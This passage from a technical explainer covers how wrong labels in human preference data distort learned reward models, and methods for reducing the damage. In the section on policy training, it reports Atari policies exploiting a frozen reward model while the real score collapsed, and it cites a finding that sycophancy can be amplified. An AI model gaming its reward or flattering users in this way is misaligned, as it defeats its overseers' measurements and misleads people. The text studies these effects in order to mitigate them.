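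A classifier that sees one answer at a time would flag many correct labels. Suppose that one prompt has answers worth 8 and 7 points, and another has answers worth 3 and 2. A labeller who makes no mistakes would choose the 8 and the 3 and reject the 7 and the 2. The classifier would predict that the 7 was chosen and the 3 rejected, so it would flag half of the labels even though all of them are correct. A fairer test would have the classifier compare the two answers to the same prompt. Even then, a flag could mean that the labeller had an unusual but legitimate preference, or that the classifier was wrong.

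A low flagged percentage doesn't prove that the labels are good either, since a classifier learns any bias that the labellers share. UltraFeedback, with about 6% flagged, once had a fault in its scores. As Wu notes, correcting the fault changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found it only by reading the data, months after the dataset's release.

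## What wrong labels do to the learned reward

Random labelling errors average out, but they make the learned reward less distinct and increase the number of labels a project needs. Systematic errors don't average out and can reverse the reward model's ranking.

### Random flips shrink the gap between two scores

Suppose a labeller prefers segment A to segment B with probability $p$, and a slip reverses the recorded label with probability $e$, the flip rate. A label in favour of A can come about in two ways. Either the labeller preferred A and made no slip, or the labeller preferred B and slipped. The observed probability is therefore

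$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, this is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two total rewards is the log-odds of the preference. The true gap is $\log(0.9/0.1)$, about 2.20, but a reward model that fits the observed labels learns $\log(0.74/0.26)$, about 1.05.

The order survives, because

$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

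For any flip rate below 50%, the observed probability stays on the same side of one half as the true one. At 50%, the labels contain no information, and above 50%, the observed probability is on the opposite side. The table gives the gaps for a flip rate of 20%.

| True preference for A | Observed preference | True gap | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
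| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

When 20% of labels are flipped at random, the observed preference can't exceed 80%, however strong the true preference is. The fitted reward gap therefore can't exceed 1.39, the log-odds of 80%, so flips shrink wide gaps the most.

If every reward gap shrank by the same factor, the harm would be small, because halving all rewards doesn't change which policy earns the most. Ibarz and colleagues also rescaled their reward model's output to a fixed spread, which would cancel such a change. The scale matters more in language-model training, where halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

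Uneven shrinkage also changes the trade-offs. Suppose avoiding a crash is worth 4.60 points and driving slightly faster is worth 0.20, a ratio of about 23. In the fitted rewards the ratio is only about 11, so a policy trained on them would accept roughly twice the risk of crashing for the same gain in speed.

### What random flips cost in labels

To learn which of two segments is better, a team needs enough labels to distinguish the observed preference rate from one half. For a close pair, randomly flipping a fraction $e$ of the labels multiplies the rate's expected distance from one half by $(1-2e)$ and barely changes the sampling error. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so the team needs $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels as it would without flips.

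If the true preference for one response in a pair is 55%, about 400 correctly recorded labels put the expected result two standard errors from an even split. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the expected preference falls to 53%, and reaching two standard errors takes about 1,100 labels.

| Flip rate | Information per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 1.2 times as many |
| 10% | 64% | 1.6 times |
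| 20% | 36% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 16% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 4% | 25 times |

These figures hold for pairs that are nearly even. The general expression for the information that remains is

$$(1-2e)^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{p'(1-p')}$$

If the true preference is 90% and 20% of labels are flipped, each label carries about 17% as much information as it would without flips, so the team needs 5.9 times as many labels. A few labels are enough to order such a pair, so the added burden is smaller than it sounds.

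At the 2017 wage, 5,000 judgements of video clips cost $36, so buying 2.8 times as many labels adds about $64. For the practising lawyers, 5,000 comparisons would cost about $20,000, so the same increase adds about $36,000.

### When random flips do change the order

The derivation assumes that the flip rate is below 50% and the same for every pair, and that flips are independent and equally likely in both directions. It also assumes that the reward model can fit each pair's observed preference separately. This last assumption often fails because one set of scores has to fit all the pairs.

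Suppose segment A is truly 6 points better than C. Segment B is 2 points better than D, which is 2 points better than C, so B is 4 points better than C and A is the best of the four. The labellers compare A with C, B with D, and D with C, but never A with B. With a flip rate of 20% and unlimited labels, the fitted gaps are:

- **A over C:** 1.38, close to the ceiling of 1.39
- **B over D:** 0.99
- **D over C:** 0.99

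The reward model now scores B 1.97 points above C but A only 1.38 points above C, so it ranks A and B in the wrong order. Building the correct flip rate into the predicted probabilities removes this distortion. The 2017 assumption that labellers answer at random 10% of the time corrects for a flip rate of 5% in this way.

### Errors that lean one way

As an example of systematic error, suppose answer A to a question is short and correct, and answer B is longer and contains a mistake. Labellers who read both prefer A 60% of the time. But in 30% of comparisons, labellers don't read closely and choose the longer answer. The probability of a label for A is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the fitted reward gap changes from 0.41 in favour of A to 0.32 in favour of B.

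This habit changes only 18% of the labels, because in the other careless comparisons the labeller would have chosen B anyway. If random slips reversed the same share of labels, 56.4% of them would still favour A. The next table shows how often a majority of the labels would favour the right answer.

| Labels for the pair | 18% random flips | 30% chosen by length |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 74% | 21% |
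| 101 | 90% | 5% |
| 1,001 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

With random flips, more labels make the right result almost certain. With the length habit, they make the wrong result almost certain.

When labellers sometimes choose by length, the closest preferences reverse first. A 60% preference reverses once they do so in more than about 17% of comparisons, and a 90% preference once they do so in more than about 44%. Random flips average out across pairs, even with a single label per pair, but a reward model that learns to prefer length also applies that preference to prompts that nobody labelled.

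### Swapped labels in a chatbot dataset

Wu randomly swapped the labels on a share of the 160,800 training pairs in hh-rlhf to measure the effect on reward models. He trained models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which was right on about 67% of the test pairs when no training labels were swapped.

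| Labels swapped | Loss of accuracy | Test pairs where the choice differs from the clean model's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

The average margin between the preferred and rejected answers fell much faster than accuracy. Wu estimated that swapping 16.3% of labels halved the margin for the smaller model, and swapping 32.6% halved it for the larger one. These swaps were in addition to the errors already in the dataset.

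Most of this fits the derivation. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and random flips tend to preserve that order, but they shrink the margin between the scores even at low flip rates. The larger model is an exception because it loses less of its margin than the derivation predicts. An ideally fitted reward model would lose at least half of every margin by a flip rate of 25%. However, neither model fits the labels ideally, and Wu's estimate comes from a curve fitted to only five flip rates.

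The correlation between score and answer length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped, but it was 0.15 with 50% swapped. Wu's headline figure of 0.39 for 50% swapped is a rank correlation, so it isn't comparable with these figures. With half the labels swapped, the labels contain no preference for long answers, so any remaining link with length must come from the model or its training.

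Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, chosen by the size of the margin. Reversing labels on the pairs with the widest margins left the average margin largely intact, but reversing them on the closest pairs nearly eliminated it. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs, where people are most likely to make them, are far more harmful than the same number of errors on clear ones. The test probably overstates the danger, because Wu reversed every label in the group of close pairs, whereas a labeller who can't tell two answers apart and guesses will still be right about half the time.

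### Noise in graded labels

Graded labels, which record how much better one answer is, can be wrong in more ways than labels that record only which answer is better. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on labels with seven levels, from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Their loss function learns the boundaries between the levels. They then repeated the training with some labels corrupted.

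One experiment replaced a share of the labels with levels drawn at random. This is milder than swapping, because a random level reverses the preference only three times in seven. The second column below gives the resulting share of reversed preferences, and the last two give accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two standard tests of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

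| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

With 25% of labels replaced, the reward model matched the clean one on RM-Bench but scored 3.9 points lower on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues write that the two models match. The reward model still kept much of its accuracy when half the labels were random. At that level, accuracy on safety questions fell least, from 89.7% to 87.8% on RewardBench, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 80.4% to 61.9%.

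The other test moved labels up or down by one level. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when every label was moved. The paper calls this "systematic shift noise", but each label was equally likely to move in either direction, so the errors weren't biased towards higher or lower labels. Moving a label by one level also can't turn a preference for one answer into a preference for the other. The test shows that graded labels can be imprecise about how strong a preference is and still work, but it doesn't cover what happens when every rater favours long answers.

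The model with every label shifted had the highest RewardBench score, ahead of the model with clean labels, which suggests that differences of a few points in these results could be due to chance.

### Wrong labels in robot tasks and games

Neither of these studies trained a policy, but experiments with simulated robots and games usually do. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues trained policies on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs for each teacher that makes errors. They compared two learning methods, PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method. Both did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did badly with the teacher that flips 10% of its labels and with the one that makes most of its errors on close pairs.

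Teachers that answered "equal" for similar segments, or skipped pairs in which both segments were poor, did no such harm. On Quadruped, a difficult task with a four-legged robot, both kinds of teacher worked better than an error-free one that always named a winner. This supports the idea that "equal" answers gave Metcalf and colleagues' crowd its early advantage.

Ibarz and colleagues added errors to scripted labels at several rates in nine Atari games. At the rates they had observed in human labellers, the errors had only a minor effect in most games but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

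The likely reason is that points are rare in that game. Most pairs of clips contain no points, so the correct label is "equal". Suppose that 2% of the 6,800 pairs in a full run contain a point. The reward model could then learn what earns points from only 136 labels. If even 5% of the ties were mislabelled as preferences, the data would contain about 330 false preferences, more than twice the number of real ones.

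*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs as a standard way to represent noisy, subjective or contradictory labels. But subjective labels are rarely random. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) made the chance of an error depend on the behaviour in the clips. Some of their simulated teachers made more mistakes when two clips were similar, and others did so when the robots' torques differed greatly or when the reward model gave the clips similar total rewards.

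Li and colleagues corrupted 10% to 40% of the labels on six robot tasks and trained policies with RIME, a method designed to filter out randomly flipped labels. Some patterned errors made RIME's policies significantly worse than random flips did, and methods with no filter did better than RIME in most settings. But on the walking robot, errors tied to torque did less damage than random flips, and the difference grew with the error rate. The researchers also found that language-model labellers made mistakes that resembled the patterned errors.

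### How policy training magnifies small errors

Training a policy favours behaviour that the reward model scores highly, whether that behaviour is good or just overrated. Suppose a reward model is perfect except that it greatly overrates one behaviour in 1,000. About 0.2% of random test pairs include such a behaviour, and the reward model gets about half of those wrong, so its accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. But a policy that tries 10,000 behaviours will almost certainly find an overrated one. Because that behaviour scores higher than anything else, training then makes it more common, and overrated behaviour may grow from 0.1% of what the policy does to nearly all of it.

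Ordinary errors have the same effect, but weaker. Suppose the quality of answers varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the reward model's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If a program picks the highest-scoring of 64 answers, the winner's score will be too high by about half a point on average. The errors cancel out over all 64 answers, but the program tends to pick an answer whose error is positive.

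Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run of each Atari game, froze it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies did much worse than policies trained while labelling continued. They exploited flaws in the reward model, so the predicted reward rose sharply while the game's score collapsed. The labels came from a scripted teacher that made no errors, so even correct labels can leave gaps in the learned reward for a policy to exploit.

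When labelling continued during training, labellers could penalise the exploit once it became common, and Ibarz and colleagues saw no lasting problem of this kind. In some runs, especially those with noisy labels, the score still dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose.

Wu tested selection on chatbot answers, which is a mild form of policy training, without training a policy. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model trained on partly swapped labels picked the one it scored highest. A second reward model, trained on the original labels, then scored that answer. The gain over a random answer shrank as more labels were swapped, from 0.335 points with none swapped to nothing with 50% swapped.

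The corrupted reward models nevertheless gave their chosen answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew. This happens with any scoring rule, even a random one, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of eight. A rising score during training is therefore not evidence that the policy is improving.

Systematic errors are even more dangerous, because they give the policy a simple rule to follow. Wu cites a 2026 paper by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, who found that when labellers are biased towards sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), training can amplify it.

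### What held-out accuracy leaves out

The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on pairs it didn't see during training, but accuracy reflects only the net change. In Wu's experiment, swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 points but changed the model's choice on 11.3% of test pairs. If each change made a right choice wrong or a wrong one right, about 6.1% of pairs got worse and 5.2% got better. Some of these changes would also occur between two models trained on identical labels, but they show that many choices can change while accuracy stays nearly constant.

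Errors in the test labels also make the damage look smaller than it is. The flip-rate formula applies to accuracy as well as preferences, so if 20% of test labels are wrong, a real loss of 5 points appears as a loss of 3. If the test labellers share the training labellers' systematic error, a reward model can gain measured accuracy by learning that error. Wu found that statistical comparisons with a clean reward model reliably detected swapping rates of 20% or more, but a team with noisy labels has no clean model to compare with.

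Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Afsharrad and colleagues compared the sizes of the mistakes two reward models made on RewardBench. The model trained with the standard loss misranked 433 pairs, by 3.8 points on average and by up to 20, while the model trained on graded labels misranked 282 pairs by an average of 0.5. The sizes aren't strictly comparable, because the two models may use different scales, but training pushes a policy much harder towards a wrong answer that scores 20 points too high than towards one that scores half a point too high.

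A reward model could also get all the pairs that matter most wrong and still have high accuracy, because those pairs may be rare. *STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two nearly identical stretches of driving, one of which includes a single fatal step, failing to avoid a pedestrian. A person would reject that stretch at once, but a reward model has difficulty finding the step responsible.

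A reward model can also fit its labels poorly and still train a good policy. In Enduro, the reward model of Ibarz and colleagues fitted its labels worse than in any other game, with a loss more than four times the lowest possible. Points in Enduro build up continuously, so very similar clips often differed by a point, and the reward model missed these differences. But it learned that crashes were bad, and the policy played better than the human expert.

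*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) directly compares accuracy with the quality of the trained policy. Its method uses extra labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. When the researchers randomised these labels, win rates fell for both versions of the method, but one version was no less accurate on test pairs like those it had trained on.

### Effects on finished language models

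Studies disagree about how much noisy labels harm the finished language model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) flipped labels with a probability that depended on the example, then trained policies with Direct Preference Optimization and a related method, SimPO. It compared 1,000 of each policy's answers with those of the starting model. Both policies' win rates dropped rapidly as the share of flipped labels grew.

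The evidence for robustness comes mostly from reward models. Wu cites a 2024 study by Shen, Sharma and Qin in which reward models appeared to tolerate random flips of up to 30% or 40% of the labels. But Wu also cites a proof by El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou that uncorrected errors in the reward make GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, settle on a strictly worse policy.

Pan and colleagues deliberately corrupted safety labels, trained reward models on them, and used those models to train policies with GRPO. One reward model learned from the corrupted labels directly, and the others used methods that reduce the influence of doubtful labels. The best of these methods cut the reward model's squared error by about 24%, but the finished policies improved less. Their scores rose by between 1.2 and 5.1 points out of 100 across two language models and three safety tests. If the gains came from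 removing noise, the noise had lowered scores by at least that much. The full reduction could be larger, because Pan and colleagues did not train a comparison policy on clean labels.

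## Reducing the damage within a fixed budget

### More raters or more pairs

Suppose a team can pay for 3,000 judgements from raters who are each right 80% of the time. It can label 3,000 pairs once each, or label fewer pairs several times and take the majority vote. If the raters err independently, the probability that a majority of three is right is

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

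A majority vote of five labellers is right 94.2% of the time. Each label is more accurate, but the team gets fewer of them for the same budget. The table uses the $(1-2e)^2$ rule from the previous section, which gives a label's information as a share of a correct label's.

| Design | Accuracy of each label | Information per label | Information per judgement | Equivalent number of correct labels |
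|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 pairs, 1 rater each | 80.0% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1,080 |
| 1,000 pairs, 3 raters each | 89.6% | 0.63 | 0.21 | 627 |
| 600 pairs, 5 raters each | 94.2% | 0.78 | 0.16 | 469 |

Labelling each pair once gives the reward model the most to learn from. Three raters who are each right 80% of the time split two to one on 48% of pairs. On those pairs, two opposing votes cancel out, so the team pays for three labels but the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single label.

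Recording the split instead of just the winner raises the information per judgement only from 0.21 to 0.22. Asking a third rater only when the first two disagree works better. It gives the same majority with an average of 2.32 judgements per pair, which raises the information per judgement to 0.27, still below the 0.36 from judging each pair once. Labelling more pairs is better at any level of rater accuracy, although the advantage shrinks as raters get worse. When raters are barely better than guessing, a majority of three keeps about three-quarters of the information that three judgements on separate pairs would give.

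Repeated labelling can still make sense, for example when pairs are scarce or expensive, as they are when each clip requires a trial on a real robot. With raters who are right 80% of the time, using three raters per pair is better once a new pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a judgement.

Collecting several labels per pair is also worthwhile for a test set, because wrong labels lower the measured accuracy however many pairs there are. If each label is right 80% of the time, a perfect reward model would score only 80% against single labels but 94% against majorities of five. A team that doesn't know how accurate its raters are also needs several of them to label some of the same pairs, though these can be a small part of the data.

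### Estimating each rater's reliability

A majority vote gives every rater the same weight. If one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, their majority is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the first rater alone. If the team knew these accuracies, it could weight each vote by the log-odds that it is right, as a label model does with hand-written rules. The first rater would get a weight of 2.20 and the others 0.41 each, so the two weaker raters could not outvote the first.

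Checking raters against expert labels would reveal their accuracy, but experts are expensive. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate it from the votes alone. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, adapt it to preference labels with three possible answers: A, B or a tie. (This is a different Huang from the one who worked on *Codifying the Judge*.)

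The method gives each rater a **confusion matrix**, a table with the probability of each answer for each possible true answer. A rater who avoids committing, for example, has high probabilities in the "tie" column. The procedure has four steps:

1. Guess the true answer for each pair, usually by majority vote.
2. For each rater, work out how often they gave each answer when the guess was A, B or a tie. These shares fill in the confusion matrix.
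3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each true answer for each pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers settle.

Step 3 is an application of Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{true answer is } t) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the share of all pairs whose true answer is $t$, $y_j$ is rater $j$'s vote, and $C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$ is the probability that rater $j$ casts that vote when the true answer is $t$. The product includes only the raters who judged the pair, so no rater has to label every pair.

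As an example, take three raters who are right 90%, 90% and 60% of the time, with no ties and with A and B equally likely to be better. With enough pairs, the estimates develop as follows:

| Estimated accuracy | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the majority vote | 91.0% | 91.0% | 67.0% |
| After the second pass | 90.1% | 90.1% | 61.5% |
| After the third pass | 90.0% | 90.0% | 60.3% |

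The first estimate overstates Rater 3's accuracy because Rater 3's own vote helps decide the majority. Once the estimates settle, the chance that a two-to-one majority is right depends heavily on who is in it. Raters 1 and 2 are right 98% of the time when they outvote Rater 3, but a majority of Rater 3 and one of the others is right only 60% of the time. Training can use these probabilities as labels, just as it can use a language model's.

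Huang and colleagues instead label each pair with its most probable answer and drop pairs where that answer is a tie. They then give more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree, though a pair with evenly divided raters still gets at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

The reliability method was tested on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, and on a version of HelpSteer2 that keeps the raters' disagreements and has 11,824 comparisons. The table shows win rates against an early GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. SimPO and IPO are variants of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). In each pair of columns, the first result is from weighting all raters equally and the second is from the reliability method.

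| Training | Llama-3-8B, equal | Llama-3-8B, reliability | Qwen2.5-7B, equal | Qwen2.5-7B, reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, MultiPref | 43.7% | 46.6% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| SimPO, MultiPref | 36.1% | 37.6% | 82.8% | 85.2% |
| IPO, MultiPref | 51.9% | 53.1% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| DPO, HelpSteer2 | 35.0% | 36.7% | 74.8% | 76.9% |
| SimPO, HelpSteer2 | 6.1% | 26.1% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| IPO, HelpSteer2 | 40.0% | 41.8% | 76.4% | 78.5% |

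The reliability method did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, but only four of the improvements were statistically significant. The largest improvement was for the Llama model trained with SimPO on HelpSteer2, but even with the reliability method, this training lowered the model's win rate from the 36.9% it had before any preference training.

Part of the benefit probably comes from discarding doubtful pairs. On MultiPref, the share of pairs treated as ties rose from 12% to 29%. Removing the pairs on which annotators had reported the least confidence raised the Llama model's DPO result from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half the gain from the full method. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of ratings as if it were one person. They report systematic differences between positions, but these don't show how reliable any particular rater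 was.

The estimates also need enough labels from each person. Most of the MultiPref annotators who appeared very unreliable had simply labelled very few pairs.

### Finding the weights from agreement alone

The Dawid–Skene procedure needs several passes, but a spectral method can find the weights in one calculation. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) used such a method, first published in 2014, to train simulated robots.

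The idea is that accurate raters agree with one another more often than they agree with raters who guess. Write each vote as 1 or −1, and let $a_i$ be rater $i$'s accuracy. If errors are independent and both answers are equally common, the covariance between two raters' votes is

$$(2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

For the three raters in the last example, the covariance is 0.64 between Raters 1 and 2, and 0.16 between Rater 3 and each of the others. Multiplying Rater 1's two covariances and dividing by the covariance between Raters 2 and 3 gives 0.64 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 0.64, which is $(2a_1-1)^2$. We can therefore calculate that Rater 1's accuracy is 90% without knowing any correct answers.

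In a larger crowd, the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix gives all raters their weights at once, each roughly proportional to $2a_i - 1$. The label is the sign of the weighted sum of their votes.

Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 raters, using the error settings from *B-Pref* to produce error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. The spectral labels were more accurate than majority votes in about 90% of the crowds, usually by up to 4 percentage points, and were nearly always more accurate than the best individual rater. The advantage was larger in crowds whose raters varied more in accuracy.

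They then trained policies on three walking and running tasks. With one crowd, the spectral method was expected to have an advantage of about 4 points over majority voting. It produced better policies on all three tasks, and on two of them the policies came close to those trained with an error-free teacher. The policies differed less with another crowd, where the two methods were expected to be about equally accurate.

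The method requires every rater to label every pair, which uses the budget inefficiently. Even if the combined label were always right, 15 raters per pair would provide only 0.07 units of information per judgement, compared with 0.25 for single labels from raters who are right 75% of the time. Weighting is therefore useful for data that already has several votes per pair, but it is not a good reason to buy more votes.

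The weights can also show that raters disagree about goals. In another simulation, 11 raters wanted a hopping robot to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the minority's weights were mostly below zero and the majority's above it, which distinguished the two groups. Later, the robot learned to do both, and the groups stopped disagreeing about its behaviour. A clustering program used the weights to sort a crowd of 150 raters into two groups, and the combined labels for each group had an error rate of about 1% or less. A team could then train a separate reward model for each group.

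### Errors that most raters share

Both methods assume that raters err independently and that most try to apply the same standard. If most raters make the same mistake, the methods can produce worse labels than a simple vote.

Suppose seven of ten raters always choose the longer answer, while the other three read carefully and are always right. If the longer answer is better in half the pairs, the raters vote seven to three for the wrong answer in the other half. Because the seven always agree with one another, the weighting procedure estimates that they are nearly perfect. The careful raters agree with them only half the time, so they appear to be guessing, and their weight falls to zero. The wrong labels then look almost certain, whereas the unweighted votes at least showed that the raters disagreed.

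More votes can't average out a systematic error, so the team needs information from outside the crowd. It can have experts label a few dozen pairs, treat those labels as the true answers in the Dawid–Skene procedure, and estimate the rest as before. The shorter answer should be better in some of those pairs, since only these would reveal a bias towards longer answers.

### Training methods that expect mistakes

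A team with one label per pair can't compare raters' votes, but it can train the reward model in a way that allows for errors. The oldest example is the assumption by Christiano and colleagues that labellers answer at random 10% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry model gives a label the probability $P$, the reward model is trained as though the probability were

$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.05$$

Assuming that 10% of answers are random mainly affects labels that contradict the reward model, which have the most influence under the standard loss. If the model scores one option far above the other and a label favours the lower-scored one, that label has almost no effect, because a random answer is a more likely explanation than a real preference.

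**Label smoothing** looks similar but changes the label instead of the prediction. With 10% smoothing, the label (1, 0) becomes (0.95, 0.05). The table shows how strongly a contradictory label narrows the gap between two total rewards, on the scale used in the first section.

| Gap between the totals | Standard loss | 10% random answers | 10% label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
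| 4 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.95 |

Label smoothing barely reduces the influence of a wrong label, which may explain why it has worked poorly. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested it with the *B-Pref* teacher that flips 30% of labels at random. Adding smoothing to PEBBLE changed the score from 431 to 425 on a walking task and from 125 to 117 on a four-legged robot. The success rate rose from 22% to 28% for pressing a button and fell from 9% to 4% for hammering a nail. All four differences were within the variation between runs.

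The 10% assumption also means that if the reward model is confident and wrong, a correct label that contradicts it will be ignored just like a mistaken one.

#### Filtering and reversing suspect labels

RIME goes further and removes suspect labels. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so RIME treats a label that still has a high loss after some training as more likely to be wrong.

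RIME sets its loss threshold using the labels it currently treats as correct. Suppose the highest loss among them is 0.1, which means the reward model gives each of them a probability of at least 90.5%. If one of those labels had been flipped, its probability would be at most 9.5% and its loss at least 2.35. RIME takes 2.35 as its basic threshold and adds a margin, which shrinks during training, to allow for new kinds of behaviour. It keeps labels below the threshold in the training data and leaves out most of those above it, but if the reward model gives a label a probability of less than one in 1,000, RIME reverses the label and uses it.

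A filter based on an untrained reward model would select labels poorly, so RIME first trains the reward model to score how unusual each state is. The policy uses the same measure to explore before any labels arrive.

Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with other methods at a 30% flip rate. The simplest alternative, adaptive denoising, drops up to 30% of labels, starting with those that have the highest loss. The first two columns show scores and the last two show success rates.

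| Method | Walking | Four-legged walking | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, no protection | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| PEBBLE with adaptive denoising | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Dropping the worst-fitting labels accounts for much of the improvement, especially on the second and third tasks. RIME's results also depended on having enough labels. With 10,000 labels for the button task, its success rate was 99.9% when 10% of the labels were flipped but only 39% when 30% were flipped. Doubling the labels to 20,000 raised the success rate at 30% flipped to 80%.

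Five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels for teaching a one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts, yet RIME's policy learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE's. If those disagreements had been random errors, the 100 labels would have carried about as much information as four correct ones. Most of the disagreements therefore probably concerned nearly equal clips or reflected a different idea of a good backflip.

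Filtering by loss, like the schemes for correcting AI labels, misses errors that follow a pattern, because the reward model learns the pattern too. This would explain why RIME did worse than methods with no filter in most of the previous section's tests with patterned errors.

#### Restricting the reward model

Another approach keeps all the labels but makes the reward model less responsive to any one of them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023), the reward model first converts each step into a small set of random numbers, then calculates a reward from them. A penalty pushes the distribution of those numbers towards the same standard bell curve for every step. The reward model can then score two steps differently only if the labels support the difference strongly enough to outweigh the penalty.

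The penalty worked best when it was much stronger than usual. On a running task, raising its weight from 1 to 10 and then to 100 increased the policy's score from about 200 to 400 and then to nearly 600. Xue and colleagues also trained several reward models and gave more weight to those whose distributions were further from the bell curve, which they took as a sign of confidence. Weighting the models equally made training less stable.

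The test used 100 simulated annotators who differed in how short-sighted, random and error-prone they were. With these annotators, PEBBLE scored about half as much on the walking task as it did with a perfect teacher, and the new method recovered almost all of the loss. The method gave little benefit with a single imperfect annotator, some with ten, and much more with 100. These results show that it copes with different kinds of error, but all the annotators judged by the same true reward, so it wasn't tested on people who want different things.

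#### Leaving some labels unmatched

Pan and colleagues look for labels that conflict with the reward model's scores for similar answers. They use optimal transport, a mathematical method that matches the items in two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. One collection contains the answers with their recorded labels, and the other contains the answers with the reward model's predicted scores. The difference between two items is small if the answers are similar in meaning and the recorded label is close to the predicted score.

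Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label, including the wrong ones. A modified version matches only a set share and leaves out the labels that fit worst. If about 20% of labels are wrong, the best share is about 80%, so a team needs a rough idea of the error rate. The program repeats the matching as the reward model improves.

On safety data with deliberately flipped labels, this cut the reward model's squared error from 0.089 to 0.057, compared with 0.062 for the best of the 15 other noise-handling methods. Matching everything gave 0.072, so much of the benefit came from leaving some labels out. The researchers did not test the method on comparisons, and they warn that it may fail when errors look like a consistent pattern in the correct labels. A crowd that always prefers longer answers would produce errors of that kind.

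### Choosing whom to ask

Besides routing pairs between people and models, a team can choose which person judges each pair. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found that a less rational rater can be more informative than the most accurate one.

Suppose A is better than B. A perfectly rational teacher always chooses A, whether the difference is small or large, so the answers give the order but not the size of the gap. A teacher who sometimes confuses similar options chooses B more often when the gap is small, so the frequency of those mistakes shows how far apart the options are.

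The Bradley–Terry model with a rationality constant $\beta$ makes this precise. If the true gap is $\Delta$, and $p$ is the probability that the teacher chooses the better option, one answer carries this much statistical information about the size of the gap:

$$\beta^2\,p\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

For a gap of 1, the result is 0.20 when $\beta$ is 1, 0.44 when $\beta$ is 2.4, 0.28 when $\beta$ is 4, and less than 0.01 when $\beta$ is 10. It is highest when the teacher chooses the better option about 92% of the time. If the teacher is more reliable than that, its answers contain less information about how much better that option is.

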